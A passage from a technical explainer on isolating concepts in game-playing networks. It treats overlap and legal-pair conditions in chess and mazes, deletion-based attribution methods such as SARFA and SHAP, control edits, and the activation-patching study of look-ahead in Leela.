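To calculate it, one compares the response with and without the target at each setting of the rivals, then averages the differences over a distribution P\* of settings. Both terms use the same distribution, so differences in the listed rivals can't contribute to the result. The original formula also averages over readers, which is unnecessary for a single network that always gives the same response to the same input.

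The bundled effect of one edit is Y(s′) − Y(s). Over a collection of positions, it becomes

E[Y | c = 1] − E[Y | c = 0],

where the rivals may have one distribution when the target is present and another when it is absent. Lin and colleagues call this the *natural* effect.

Suppose a network adds 0.05 to its value for White when White threatens a queen, and 0.20 when White has many legal moves. In one collection, White has many legal moves in 80% of the positions with a threat and 30% of those without. The bundled effect of a threat is then 0.05 + 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15, three times the isolated effect of 0.05. If the network added nothing for a threat, the bundled effect would still be 0.10.

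The bundled effect is sometimes the better thing to measure. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael preferred it in their earlier paper, *Text-Transport* (2023), where they argued that because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret. Someone who wants to predict how a network will respond to threats in ordinary games has a similar reason to include the extra moves that usually accompany threats. But if the question is whether the network uses threats at all, the 0.15 in the example is misleading.

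Isolation also depends on how well the list describes the positions. The notation Y(c, r) implies that c and r determine the response, but many different boards can share the same values of both. If boards with the target also tend to have some unlisted feature, that feature can still contribute to the difference. Lin and colleagues consider the corresponding assumption about text the hardest of their three to satisfy, because any workable description of a text leaves something out.

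### Overlap, and the cost of a longer list

The isolated effect requires a comparison at each setting of the rivals, so positions with and without the target have to exist at that setting. This condition is called *overlap*. For a target with two values it is

0 < P(c = 1 | r) < 1

at every setting r. If the rivals determine the target, the probability is always 0 or 1. One of the two terms in the isolated effect then describes positions that do not exist. White's total mobility, for instance, has no isolated effect when the list of rivals includes the number of moves available to each white piece.

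Lin and colleagues argue that overlap is a reasonable assumption for text because an incomplete description of the rest of a text can't completely determine the attribute of interest. This argument does not hold for games, where even a very incomplete description can determine the attribute if a rule ties it to one item in the description.

Overlap can also be weak. In the simplest version of the method, which averages over all the texts in a collection, each observation gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its target value given the rivals. If threats occur in half the positions at some setting of the rivals, a position with a threat has a weight of 2. If threats occur in only 1% of those positions, the weight is 100, and a few unusual positions can dominate the estimate.

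This makes the length of the list a compromise. Lin and colleagues express it as a limit on the bias that comes from leaving things out:

bias² ≤ σ²ν²C_Y²C_D².

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the response from the target and the listed rivals, and ν² is the average squared weight. The two C terms describe how much the omitted quantities could add to the prediction of the response and to the weights. Listing more rivals usually lowers σ², because they explain more of the response, and raises ν², because fewer observations are comparable.

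They tested this on Amazon reviews, using artificial counts of "helpful" votes generated from ten categories of words so that they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates moved closer to the truth even though overlap worsened. Overlap was a bigger problem in a second test, on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs. They used several language models to describe the posts numerically, and the long description from one of them, MPNet, gave a much larger ν² than any of the alternatives, which suggested that some kinds of post appeared almost exclusively with one drug.

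In a game, the list of rivals can grow until no overlap remains. If it covers the whole state, including the contents of every square and the player to move, each setting of the rivals matches exactly one state, and the target has only one value there. Philosophers would say that the target *supervenes* on the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another when things can't differ in the first without also differing in the second. For example, a threat can't appear on a chessboard unless something on the board changes.

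So nobody can change one concept and nothing else. Spirtes argues in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as manipulating a particular variable depends on which other variables the causal model includes. Likewise, a claim to have isolated a concept is incomplete unless it lists the rival concepts that stayed the same.

### The legal-pair condition

For games, the requirement comes down to whether a suitable second position exists. An experimenter can isolate a target concept c at a state s only if there is a legal state s′ such that

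c(s′) ≠ c(s), and rⱼ(s′) = rⱼ(s) for every listed rival rⱼ.

Under FIDE's laws, a chess position is illegal if no series of legal moves could have produced it. Each additional rival adds another equation that s′ must satisfy, so a longer list can eliminate legal pairs but never create them.

This condition applies to one state at a time, whereas overlap applies to every setting of the rivals. For a target with two values, overlap is possible across all legal states exactly when every legal state has such a partner. If a legal partner exists but isn't in a database of human games, the experimenter can construct it.

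Suppose the target is "White's rook attacks Black's queen" and the only rival is "Black's queen attacks White's rook". The five-piece position, where neither piece attacks the other, then has no legal partner, because a rook can't attack a queen without the queen attacking it back.

The rule works in only one direction, however. A queen can attack a rook along a diagonal, where the rook can't attack back. This makes a legal pair possible from a different starting position. Put White's king on g1 and rook on a1, and Black's king on g8 and queen on f6, with White to move. Then move the queen to a8:

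| Derived quantity | Queen on f6 | Queen on a8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks queen | 0 | 1 |
| Queen attacks rook | 1 | 1 |
| White's material | 5 | 5 |
| Rook's moves | 12 | 12 |
| White's legal moves | 15 | 15 |
| White's passed pawns | 0 | 0 |
| White can give check | 1 | 1 |

These are the seven quantities from section 1's first change table, and only the target differs. The queen keeps White's king off two squares in both positions, f1 and f2 in the first and g2 and h1 in the second. The rook can give check on a8 in both, though in the second it does so by capturing the queen.

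The pair isolates the threat from those six rivals, which neither pawn edit in section 1 could do, but it does not isolate the threat from everything. The queen has moved from near the middle of the board to a corner, and if it were Black's turn, the queen would have 19 moves instead of 25. A network that gives lower scores to positions with an active opposing queen might score the second position higher without detecting the threat.

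With "queen attacks rook" as the only rival, overlap fails wherever that rival is 0, so an experimenter can't report an isolated effect averaged over all positions. Lin and colleagues offer an alternative that averages only over the rival settings found where the target is present. It requires P(c = 1 | r) to be less than 1, but allows it to be 0. That condition holds here because the rival is 1 in every position where the rook attacks the queen, and also in some positions where it doesn't. The experimenter can therefore estimate how much existing threats matter to the network, but not what a threat would do in a position where the queen doesn't attack the rook.

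Whether a concept is separable always, sometimes or never depends on the list as much as on the concept:

| Target concept | Listed rivals | When a legal pair exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is in the maze's top-right corner | Position of every wall, position of the mouse | Always |
| Rook attacks queen | Queen attacks rook | Sometimes |
| Queen can legally capture rook | Rook attacks queen, queen attacks rook | Sometimes |
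| Rook attacks queen | Queen attacks rook along a file or rank | Never |
| White's mobility | Number of moves of each white piece | Never |

The first row assumes that the corner is open, that the mouse is elsewhere and that the cheese has at least one other square to go to. The experimenter can then move the cheese into or out of the corner without moving anything else. Adding path length to the rivals can change the answer. In an open three-by-three grid with the mouse at (1,1), the top-right corner is four steps away and every other square is closer. If the walls and the mouse must stay put, moving the cheese out of the corner always shortens the path. A larger maze may have another square at the same distance.

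The two middle rows about attacks differ only in how they describe the rival. When the second row limits the rival to attacks along a file or rank, the rival has the same value as the target in every legal state, so diagonal attacks can no longer distinguish the two.

When two pieces attack each other, a pin can stop one from legally capturing the other while leaving both attacks in place. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and a bishop on b3, and Black has a king on g8 and a queen on d5, with Black to move. The rook and queen attack each other along the d-file, but the queen can't legally take the rook because the bishop pins it to its king along the diagonal from b3 to g8. Moving the bishop to b2 ends the pin, so "queen can legally capture rook" changes from false to true. The rook and queen attack each other both before and after the move, since a pinned piece still counts as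 attacking. The move also removes the bishop's attack on the queen.

### Which side effects should stay fixed?

Some of the quantities that change along with a concept may be part of how the agent uses it, and holding those fixed can hide the effect the experimenter is looking for. So it may not be safest to hold fixed as many derived quantities as possible while still leaving a legal pair.

Causal theory distinguishes a change's *total effect*, which includes everything that follows from the change, from its *direct effect*, which remains when the other variables in the model are held fixed. In Dong's example, a person's sex affects their choice of college major partly through bias about the sexes. Someone measuring the total effect should let that bias vary. Measuring the direct effect requires holding it fixed, which Dong suspects is impossible with data from a society where such bias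 is always present.

In the pair of positions with the queen on f6 in the first and a8 in the second, the threat changes the value of the position a lot, because White can win a queen for nothing in the second but not in the first. Whether the experimenter should hold value fixed depends on the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation represents threats to the queen. A plausible rival is that it represents the position's value, meaning how well White is doing for any reason. To separate the two, the experimenter needs pairs of positions that differ in the threat but have the same value. The difficulty of finding them depends on how value is defined. If value means the result with best play, the experimenter can use positions where White has so many extra pieces that it wins with or without the threat. If value means an engine's score in pawns, winning a queen will usually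 change it even in those positions, and the experimenter has to compensate elsewhere on the board, which introduces more side effects.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network detects the threat, raises its estimate of White's chances and changes its play as a result. If the experimenter allows only pairs where the estimate stays the same, the comparison blocks the intermediate step, so finding no effect would not count against the hypothesis.

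Suppose a threat raises the network's estimate by 0.3, and a later activation is always twice the estimate. The threat's total effect on that activation is 0.6, but its direct effect, with the estimate held fixed, is 0. The threat influences the activation only by changing the estimate, so the activation contains no other information about threats. An experimenter who reported only one of these effects could easily mislead a reader about the other.

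"Value" can mean either an engine's score or the network's own estimate. The engine's score is a derived quantity, which the experimenter can calculate from the board and include in the list, while the network's estimate is part of its response. The two often rise together. Matching positions on the engine's score rules out that score as a rival explanation, but the network's estimates may still differ between those positions.

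The same choice comes up with mazes. In the three-by-three grid from section 1, a wall on the direct route lengthens the path and also changes the best first step from sideways to up. If the hypothesis is that the agent chooses where to go by comparing route lengths, it predicts that the first step will change, and restricting the experiment to mazes with the same best first step would remove most of the evidence. If the hypothesis is that an activation encodes path length, the best first step is a rival explanation, because the activation might encode that instead. The longer grid from section 1, with its new wall on (3,1), comes closer to separating path length from the best first step. The wall lengthens the path and sideways is still a best first step, but up, previously a detour, is now equally good.

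## What does removing a piece from the board measure?

A simple way to find out how much a piece matters is to take it off the board and see how far the agent's evaluation moves. Stockfish has a command for this. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) records the change, by Tomasz Sobczyk, that made the program print a value for each piece by removing it, evaluating the position and putting it back. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, write the score of a piece x as

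v(x) = E(P) − E(P∖x),

where E(P) is the engine's evaluation of position P and P∖x is the same position without x. This is the bundled effect of the deletion with its sign reversed, so a piece that helps White gets a positive score.

Tang and colleagues calculated the score for over 12 million pieces from grandmaster games, then trained a network to predict it. In one opening position, their network gave White's pawns on a2 and h2 much lower values than White's other pawns, which they attributed to the rooks on a1 and h1. Deleting either pawn leaves White a pawn down but frees the rook behind it, and the score is only the difference between the loss and the gain. A low score can therefore mean either that a piece does little or that deleting it has two large effects that nearly cancel.

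The measured value of a piece also depends on the scale of the engine's output. Tang and colleagues found that a typical rook was worth 3.77 pawns and a typical queen 5.14, far below the traditional 5 and 9. They suspect this is because Stockfish now ties its evaluation to the chances of winning. Once a player has lost the equivalent of a knight, losing more changes the likely result less and less.

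### How SARFA filters the response

An evaluation covers the whole position, but users often want to know why an agent chose a particular move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced a deletion method for this purpose, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It needs only the agent's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects from making move a in state s.

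In the main example Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) give in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it attacks both Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. Deleting White's own queen lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so older methods mark it as important even though it has no part in the tactic. Deleting Black's pawn on c6 doesn't make the bishop's move to b6 any worse, but it makes a move to b4 more attractive. Deleting White's knight on a4 makes the move to b6 specifically worse, because the knight protects that square. Puri, Verma and colleagues want a score that highlights the knight and gives less weight to the queen and the pawn.

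SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen move â is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

*Specificity* is how much this share falls after the deletion, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every move loses the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

For *relevance*, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and calculates the shares of the remaining moves, before and after the deletion. It compares the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), so K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative values and approaches 0 as those values shift. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts,

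S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either part is low.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let an agent have three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so that it chooses the first:

| Deletion | New Q-values | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (every move loses 2) | 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight (the chosen move loses 2) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn (the third move gains 3) | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

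The queen drops out completely. The pawn's score is lower than the knight's but still well above zero.

These formulas use only the agent's output, so two deletions that lead to the same Q-values get the same score, even if they change the board in different ways. Deleting the knight on a4 stops it from protecting b6, but also removes three points of White's material and lets Black's rook move down the a-file through a4. SARFA would discard the agent's response to the lost material if that response lowered every move's Q-value equally. It would keep the response to any side effect that lowered the bishop move's Q-value more than the others. The researchers' convincing explanation that the knight matters because it protects b6 comes from their understanding of chess. The score would be the same if the agent were responding to the rook's new moves.

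Deletions also change which moves are legal, and SARFA compares only those that are legal both before and after. In the five-piece position from section 1, where White's pawn on a2 stands between White's rook and Black's queen, only the king's three moves and the rook's five sideways moves are legal both with and without the pawn. The comparison therefore leaves out the capture of the queen, the most important move the deletion makes possible. The formulas also give no score to the piece that makes the chosen move, because the move disappears with the piece, yet the published map for a queen sacrifice highlights the queen.

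Puri and colleagues evaluated the method on chess puzzles. They gave fifteen puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000, either without help or with a map highlighting the pieces that one of three methods scored highly. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% with no map. With maps based on changes in the agent's overall evaluation and move probabilities they solved 41%, and with maps based on the chosen move's Q-value alone, 25%. (The paper describes this last method as marginally better than no map, which its own figures contradict.)

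In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen marked piece would outscore a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time. The figure didn't change when Puri and colleagues first removed a random unmarked piece from each puzzle. These are good results for a tool that shows people where to look. They don't show whether the agent responded to the knight as a protector of b6, because the experts didn't record why each piece mattered.

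### Averaging over every subset of pieces

Deleting one piece at a time can miss pieces that do the same job. If White has two rooks against a bare king, either rook is enough to win, so deleting one hardly changes the evaluation and both get scores near zero. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, deals with this by deleting pieces in combination. SHAP is a general method for explaining a model's output using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

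Spinnato first converts the engine's score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into a probability that White wins:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368s)).

An even position gives 0.5, and an advantage of one pawn gives about 0.59. If n is the number of pieces other than kings, the score of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S of the other pieces, and f(S) is White's winning probability with only S and the two kings on the board. The formula gives the average change in this probability when piece i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the pieces one by one. The scores add up to the difference between the full position's probability and 0.5, the value for two bare kings.

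In Spinnato's smallest example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move.

| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e3 | 98% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

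For the rook on e4, the formula gives

⅓(0.983 − 0.5) + ⅙(0.997 − 0.98) + ⅙(0.277 − 0.017) + ⅓(0.5 − 0.283) ≈ 0.28.

The other rook also gets 0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the three scores cancel.

The rooks have almost identical scores but different roles. The one on e4 stands on the diagonal between the queen and White's king, so it shields the king and can't move. The one on e3 is free to move. Deleting each from the full position has these effects:

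| Deletion | White's material | White in check | White's pinned rooks | White's legal moves | White's winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook on e3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −22.3 points |
| Rook on e4 | −5 | +1 | −1 | −6 | −21.7 points |

The scores don't show that one deletion exposes the king and the other doesn't. Averaging over subsets does not help, because every term in the formula is another deletion, with side effects that vary from term to term. For example, removing the rook from e4 puts White in check only when the queen is on the board.

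Spinnato warns that the average can also be very different from the effect of simply deleting the piece. The average takes a lot of computation, since each additional piece doubles the number of subsets. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings.

### Illegal positions and their repairs

Removing a piece can make the position illegal. This happens when the piece was shielding the king of the player not to move, as with the pinned queen in section 1. Tang and colleagues give an example from the 2023 world championship tiebreaks, where a black rook on g6 shielded the black king on h7 with White to move, so they could not score the rook.

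They skip such pieces. About 1% of their values are missing, either for this reason or because Stockfish's parallel search gave inconsistent results. They did not check whether the missing values introduce a bias. The rules make some bias certain, because a piece in an absolute pin never gets a score when the opponent is to move, even though shielding the king may be the most important thing it does.

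SHAP needs a value for every subset it uses, so Spinnato repairs illegal positions instead of skipping them. Both kings always stay on their squares, so they get no scores, and every other piece's score depends on where the kings are. In one grandmaster game that Spinnato analyses, the best move was a quiet king move to g1, and the method could not credit the king for it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* moves pieces as well as removing them, so it can score the king. Moving pieces also has side effects, such as moving the king into check.

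If a position is still illegal, Spinnato gives the turn to the other player. In one example, a white pawn on f4 stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7. It is White's move, and White's winning probability is only 3.1%. Removing the pawn makes the position illegal because the rook then attacks Black's king on White's turn. When the turn switches to Black, Black is in checkmate. The full setup appears in Spinnato's web post of the same title.

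The comparison is now between a board with the pawn and White to move, and a board without the pawn and Black to move. In this case the mate is clearly the main difference. In a less drastic case, Black would get out of check, and the pawn's score would include the value of the extra turn to Black. This one deletion raises White's chances by almost 97 points, but the pawn's Shapley value is only −0.16 because most of the other subsets contain no such mate.

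Switching the turn can't make a position legal if both kings are under attack. For example, White might have a king on e1, a queen on h4 and a knight on e4, and Black a king on a4 and a rook on e8. Deleting the knight opens the e-file to Black's rook and the fourth rank to White's queen, so the position is illegal whoever is to move. Spinnato gives such positions a default value of 0.5, the same as a draw. If the engine gave White a 95% chance with the knight on the board, deleting it would appear to lower that chance by 45 points, even though a queen normally beats a rook without help. With three pieces besides the kings, this difference has a weight of one third and adds 0.15 to the knight's score. The same default also affects the scores of the queen and the rook.

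Any comparison with the original position also involves a difference in search time, which has nothing to do with the rules. Stockfish gets five seconds to evaluate the original but only a tenth of a second for each altered position.

### How much a piece matters, and why

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object to this family of methods. Two chessboards that look almost the same can be entirely different positions. They argue that adding or removing a single piece often changes the nature of a position so much that it is hard to isolate what the piece contributed.

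Hammersborg and Strümke's alternative hides information without changing the position. They train a copy of a chess network together with a module that masks parts of its input, and penalise the module for what it leaves visible. What the mask hides cannot affect the copy's output, but the copy may be able to predict it. In a puzzle with mate in one, the module gave low importance to the king that was about to be mated, perhaps because the king stood on a common square. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose. Masking a piece also hides everything the piece does, so it isolates a concept no better than deletion does.

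Hammersborg and Strümke accept that thinking about what each piece contributes is still useful, both for evaluating positions and for playing. Spinnato notes that chess authors such as Mark Dvoretsky encourage players to remove pieces in their heads to see what matters in a position. A player who wonders whether she would be better off without her pawn on f4 wants to know the combined effect of losing the pawn and opening the file. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, adds that deletion suits games better than photographs, because a board with a piece missing is usually still a valid position, whereas erasing a cat's head from a photograph leaves an unnatural image.

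The objection is therefore stronger against claims about concepts than against claims about pieces. A deletion score can show how much a piece matters to a particular agent in a particular position, provided the researcher says how they handled illegal boards, but it can't show which concept makes the piece matter.

In one of Spinnato's endgames, White's rook scores 0.56 and Black's contributes only 0.32 to its own side. Spinnato attributes this gap to the black rook's restricted movement, as it can go to four squares and White's can go to eight. But White's rook also protects a pawn that Black's rook attacks. In addition, White's winning probability is already 97.5%, so removing Black's rook from the full board can raise it by at most 2.5 points. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

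Pálsson tries to get from pieces to concepts by explaining the scores. He works with Breakthrough, a game in which each side races to get one of its pieces to the far row, and trains a second model to predict a piece's score from a short list of its properties. The piece's row mattered most, but whether the piece was among the furthest forward and whether another piece supported it also helped predict the score. This at least suggests which concepts to test. But advancing a piece changes its row and can also make it one of the furthest forward, so the second model may assign one property an effect that belongs to the other.

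## How do experimenters choose edits and control edits?

Deleting each piece in turn is simple, but the experimenter has to accept whatever side effects the deletions happen to have. Someone who wants to test a particular concept can instead generate many edits and keep the few that suit the question. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Generate candidate edits and discard any that produce an illegal state.
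2. Compute the change table for the rest.
3. Reject edits that leave the target concept unchanged, and edits with side effects that could explain the agent's response.
4. Choose a *control edit*, which reproduces side effects of the test edit but leaves the target concept unchanged.
5. Run the agent on all the states and compare its responses.

The experimenter should settle the rules for the first four steps before starting the fifth. A chess position allows hundreds of small edits, and the experimenter may be tempted to pick the one that gives the clearest result. If the effects of 200 edits varied only by chance, in a normal distribution around zero, the largest would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero.

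### Seven possible walls

The open three-by-three maze from section 1 is small enough for an experimenter to check every candidate edit. The agent starts at (1,1) and the goal is at (3,1), which leaves seven squares where the experimenter could add a wall. The goal stays reachable in every case. Before the edit, the shortest path takes two steps, the centre square has four open neighbours, and the start and the goal have two each.

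| New wall | Path length | Number of walls | Centre's open neighbours | Moves at the start | Goal's open neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (2,3) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (3,2) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (2,2) | 0 | +1 | centre becomes a wall | 0 | 0 |
| (1,3) or (3,3) | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If path length is the target concept, the only edit that changes it is the wall on (2,1), which also changes every other quantity in the table. An experimenter who accepts only edits that change the target alone would have none to use. The alternative is to keep the wall and find a control edit.

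The wall on (2,3), on the opposite side of the maze, is a natural choice for the control edit. Like the test wall, it adds one wall and removes one open neighbour from the centre. It also leaves the path at two steps. Unlike the test wall, it doesn't reduce the number of moves at the start or open neighbours at the goal, change the best first step from sideways to up, or stand on the straight line between the agent and the goal.

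Suppose a researcher suspects that one of the agent's activations encodes path length. The activation rises by 0.9 after the test wall and by 0.4 after the control wall on (2,3). The difference of 0.5 could come from path length or from any side effect that the control doesn't match. The researcher then tries a control wall on (1,2), which, unlike the first, removes a move at the start. The activation rises by 0.8, which leaves a difference of only 0.1. With only the first control, the researcher would not have known that the promising result was this weak.

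The subtraction also assumes that a side effect contributes the same amount in both edited mazes. This may be wrong even for something as simple as the number of walls. An agent that sees the maze as a picture, like the mouse in section 1, might respond more to a wall beside it than to one on the far side of the maze.

No other single wall can take an open neighbour from both the start and the goal, as the test wall does, because (2,1) is the only square next to both. The longer grid from section 1, with the goal at (5,1), avoids this problem because a wall on (3,1) lengthens the path but isn't next to the start or the goal. If the grid is three squares high, a wall on (3,3) is a good control because it isn't next to the start or the goal either and, like the wall on (3,1), it takes an open neighbour from (3,2).

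Even here, any wall that lengthens the path must be on the straight line between the agent and the goal, because that line is the only shortest route. An agent that reacted to obstacles directly in front of the goal, without representing path length, would respond to the test wall and ignore the control. Section 5 covers sets of maze edits that separate path length from straight-line distance.

### A weak network in place of a change table

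Jenner and colleagues used a similar procedure on thousands of chess positions, but they judged side effects by how a second, much weaker chess network responded to each edit, rather than by computing a change table.

The experimenters wanted to know whether Leela looks ahead, meaning that it works out possible later moves before choosing its next one. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A small change that would spoil the mate on h4 should affect a network that looks ahead, but have little effect on one that relies on simple patterns.

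The weak network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with Leela's 109 million. Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that Leela solved and the weak network found difficult, which left about 22,500. For each one, their program tried three kinds of edit:

- adding a pawn of either colour to an empty square
- removing a pawn
- moving any piece other than a pawn to an empty square

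They left out other small edits, such as moving a pawn, to keep the search manageable. After discarding illegal positions, the program typically had a few hundred candidates, to which it applied these rules:

| What the program checked | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's probability for its original best move | Falls below 10% | The edit has to matter to Leela |
| The weak network's log odds for the same move | Fall by no more than 0.2 | The move should not become worse for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square it lands on |
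| Leela's value, as its probability of winning minus its probability of losing | Rises by no more than 0.1 | The edit should not make some other move extremely good, for instance by leaving the enemy queen open to capture |

The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 0.2 in log odds is small, and would lower a move's probability from 5% to about 4.1%.

If several edits passed, the program chose the one that least changed the weak network's probabilities across all moves. It measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

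JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the move probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from section 3. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Jenner and colleagues set the limits by looking at examples and choosing edits that seemed interesting. They say that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but that they did not tune them on the results of their experiments on Leela's activations. Avoiding this tuning matters more than the exact numbers, because a limit chosen for its results could make an effect appear where there is none. An arbitrary limit of 0.2 may make the set of edits a little better or worse.

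### What the patching found

Once each puzzle had an edited board, the experimenters could run the activation patching described in section 1, one square and one layer at a time.

In the early layers, the edited square mattered most, as expected, because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, also as expected, because Leela scores each move from its starting and landing squares. In the layers between, the most important square was where the player's follow-up move would land, such as h4 in the rook puzzle. The figures in section 1 are for this square, where the winning move's log odds fell by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, compared with 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role.

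The program kept only edits that lowered the probability Leela gave its best move from at least 50% to below 10%, so the 1.88 doesn't show how sensitive Leela is to small edits in general. But the program didn't select edits by where in the network their effect appeared, so the 10% rule can't explain why the follow-up's landing square stood out from the others.

The other squares also serve as a control. Their replacement activations came from the same edited board, so if patching merely disrupted the network, patching those squares should have done about as much harm.

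### Side effects that the weak network misses

Using a weak network has an advantage over a change table because nobody has to list the rivals in advance. If an edit changes something the weak network relies on, such as the number of legal moves, the safety of the king or a pattern without a name, the network's move probabilities will probably change and the program will reject the edit.

The filter can remove only side effects that the weak network responds to. Leela may detect many features of a position that a network with under half a per cent of its parameters doesn't. Two side effects can also cancel out in the weak network, one making a move look better and the other worse, while Leela weighs them differently. And some side effects get through because the rules don't forbid them. For example, adding or removing a pawn always changes the material by one point, and the filter allows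 this as long as the weak network's probabilities barely change.

In the puzzle with the rook, suppose an edit moves a black bishop to a square where it guards h4. The mate now fails, because the bishop can capture the rook. Leela stops favoring the knight sacrifice. The weak network gave that move little weight to begin with, so its output changes very little, and the edit passes. But the edit has changed two things about h4. White's rook can no longer give mate there later in the line, and Black now guards the square on the present board.

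If Leela's activations for h4 record which pieces guard it, patching those activations could have a large effect even if they contain nothing about a rook arriving there later. A change table with a column for the number of black pieces guarding the follow-up's landing square would have shown this confound. A possible control would be an edit that adds a black guard to another square the rook could reach. This would directly test whether guarding explains the effect, although Leela might still treat h4 as special because it is near the king.

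Jenner and colleagues also had evidence that did not rely on edited boards. Leela passes information between squares through *attention*, which assigns a weight to each pair of squares. In one part of layer 12, they set to zero only the weight that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did far more harm than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in that part together. They also trained a probe that identified the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

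Neither result involved an edit, so side effects of an edit can't explain them. Together with the patching, they are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in these puzzles, and stronger evidence than the patching alone.

The weak network also influenced which puzzles they studied. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent was capturing a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% in the original collection. The weak network apparently does badly on sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so the average effects would probably have been smaller in a more ordinary set of positions.

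### Edits that have to suit two lines of play

The original experiments followed one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) adapted the choice of edits to test whether Leela also considers an alternative line.

Cruz used puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, then gave the reply and the follow-up in both lines a probability of at least 70%. One line had to be the puzzle's official solution. Cruz excluded checkmates because Leela seemed to process them differently. The two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares, because patching a shared square would mix up their effects. The replies also couldn't land on the same squares as the follow-ups.

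Each edit then had to pass the filters for both lines. If an edit spoiled only one line, patching the other line's squares might have no effect simply because the edit hadn't spoiled that line.

Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 remained, about one in 6,700. The groups in the published results are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

This design leads to a more specific prediction than the original one. Patching a square from the alternative line should make Leela *more* likely to choose the main line, because the patch carries over only information that counts against the alternative. Patching the alternative's first landing square consistently had this effect. Patching its follow-up square often did too, and the same held with the two lines swapped. General disruption is unlikely to explain this pattern, since it would have to improve the odds of one particular move. The results still call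 for caution because the samples were small, the effect of patching the follow-up square was not consistent, and Leela already had a noticeable preference for one of the two first moves in half to two-thirds of the puzzles.

Cruz also divided the single-line puzzles by where the moves landed. Patching the follow-up's square had the largest effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. The effect was smaller when all three moves landed on different squares, and smallest when the follow-up landed on the same square as the reply, as in a recapture. This fits the earlier finding about sacrifices.

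According to Jenner and colleagues, the weak network had to give each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10% and the opponent's reply at least 50%. Two later papers that built on the same code, one by Cruz and one by Sandmann and colleagues, instead give the limits as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. The difference is unlikely to change the conclusions, but anyone repeating the experiment from Jenner and colleagues' paper alone would end up with a different set of puzzles.

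### Positions that never had a past

Like AlphaZero, Leela normally receives the seven previous boards too, and an edited position has none of its own to fill those places.

Jenner and colleagues tried filling Leela's history inputs with zeros, copies of the current board, or an invented legal sequence of earlier positions. Leela's output was usually much the same with each method, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. This is a serious problem for patching because the effect of a change in the history could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. They solved it by training Leela a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history, then gave it only the current board. The adjusted network was as strong as the original at solving puzzles and in games between the two.

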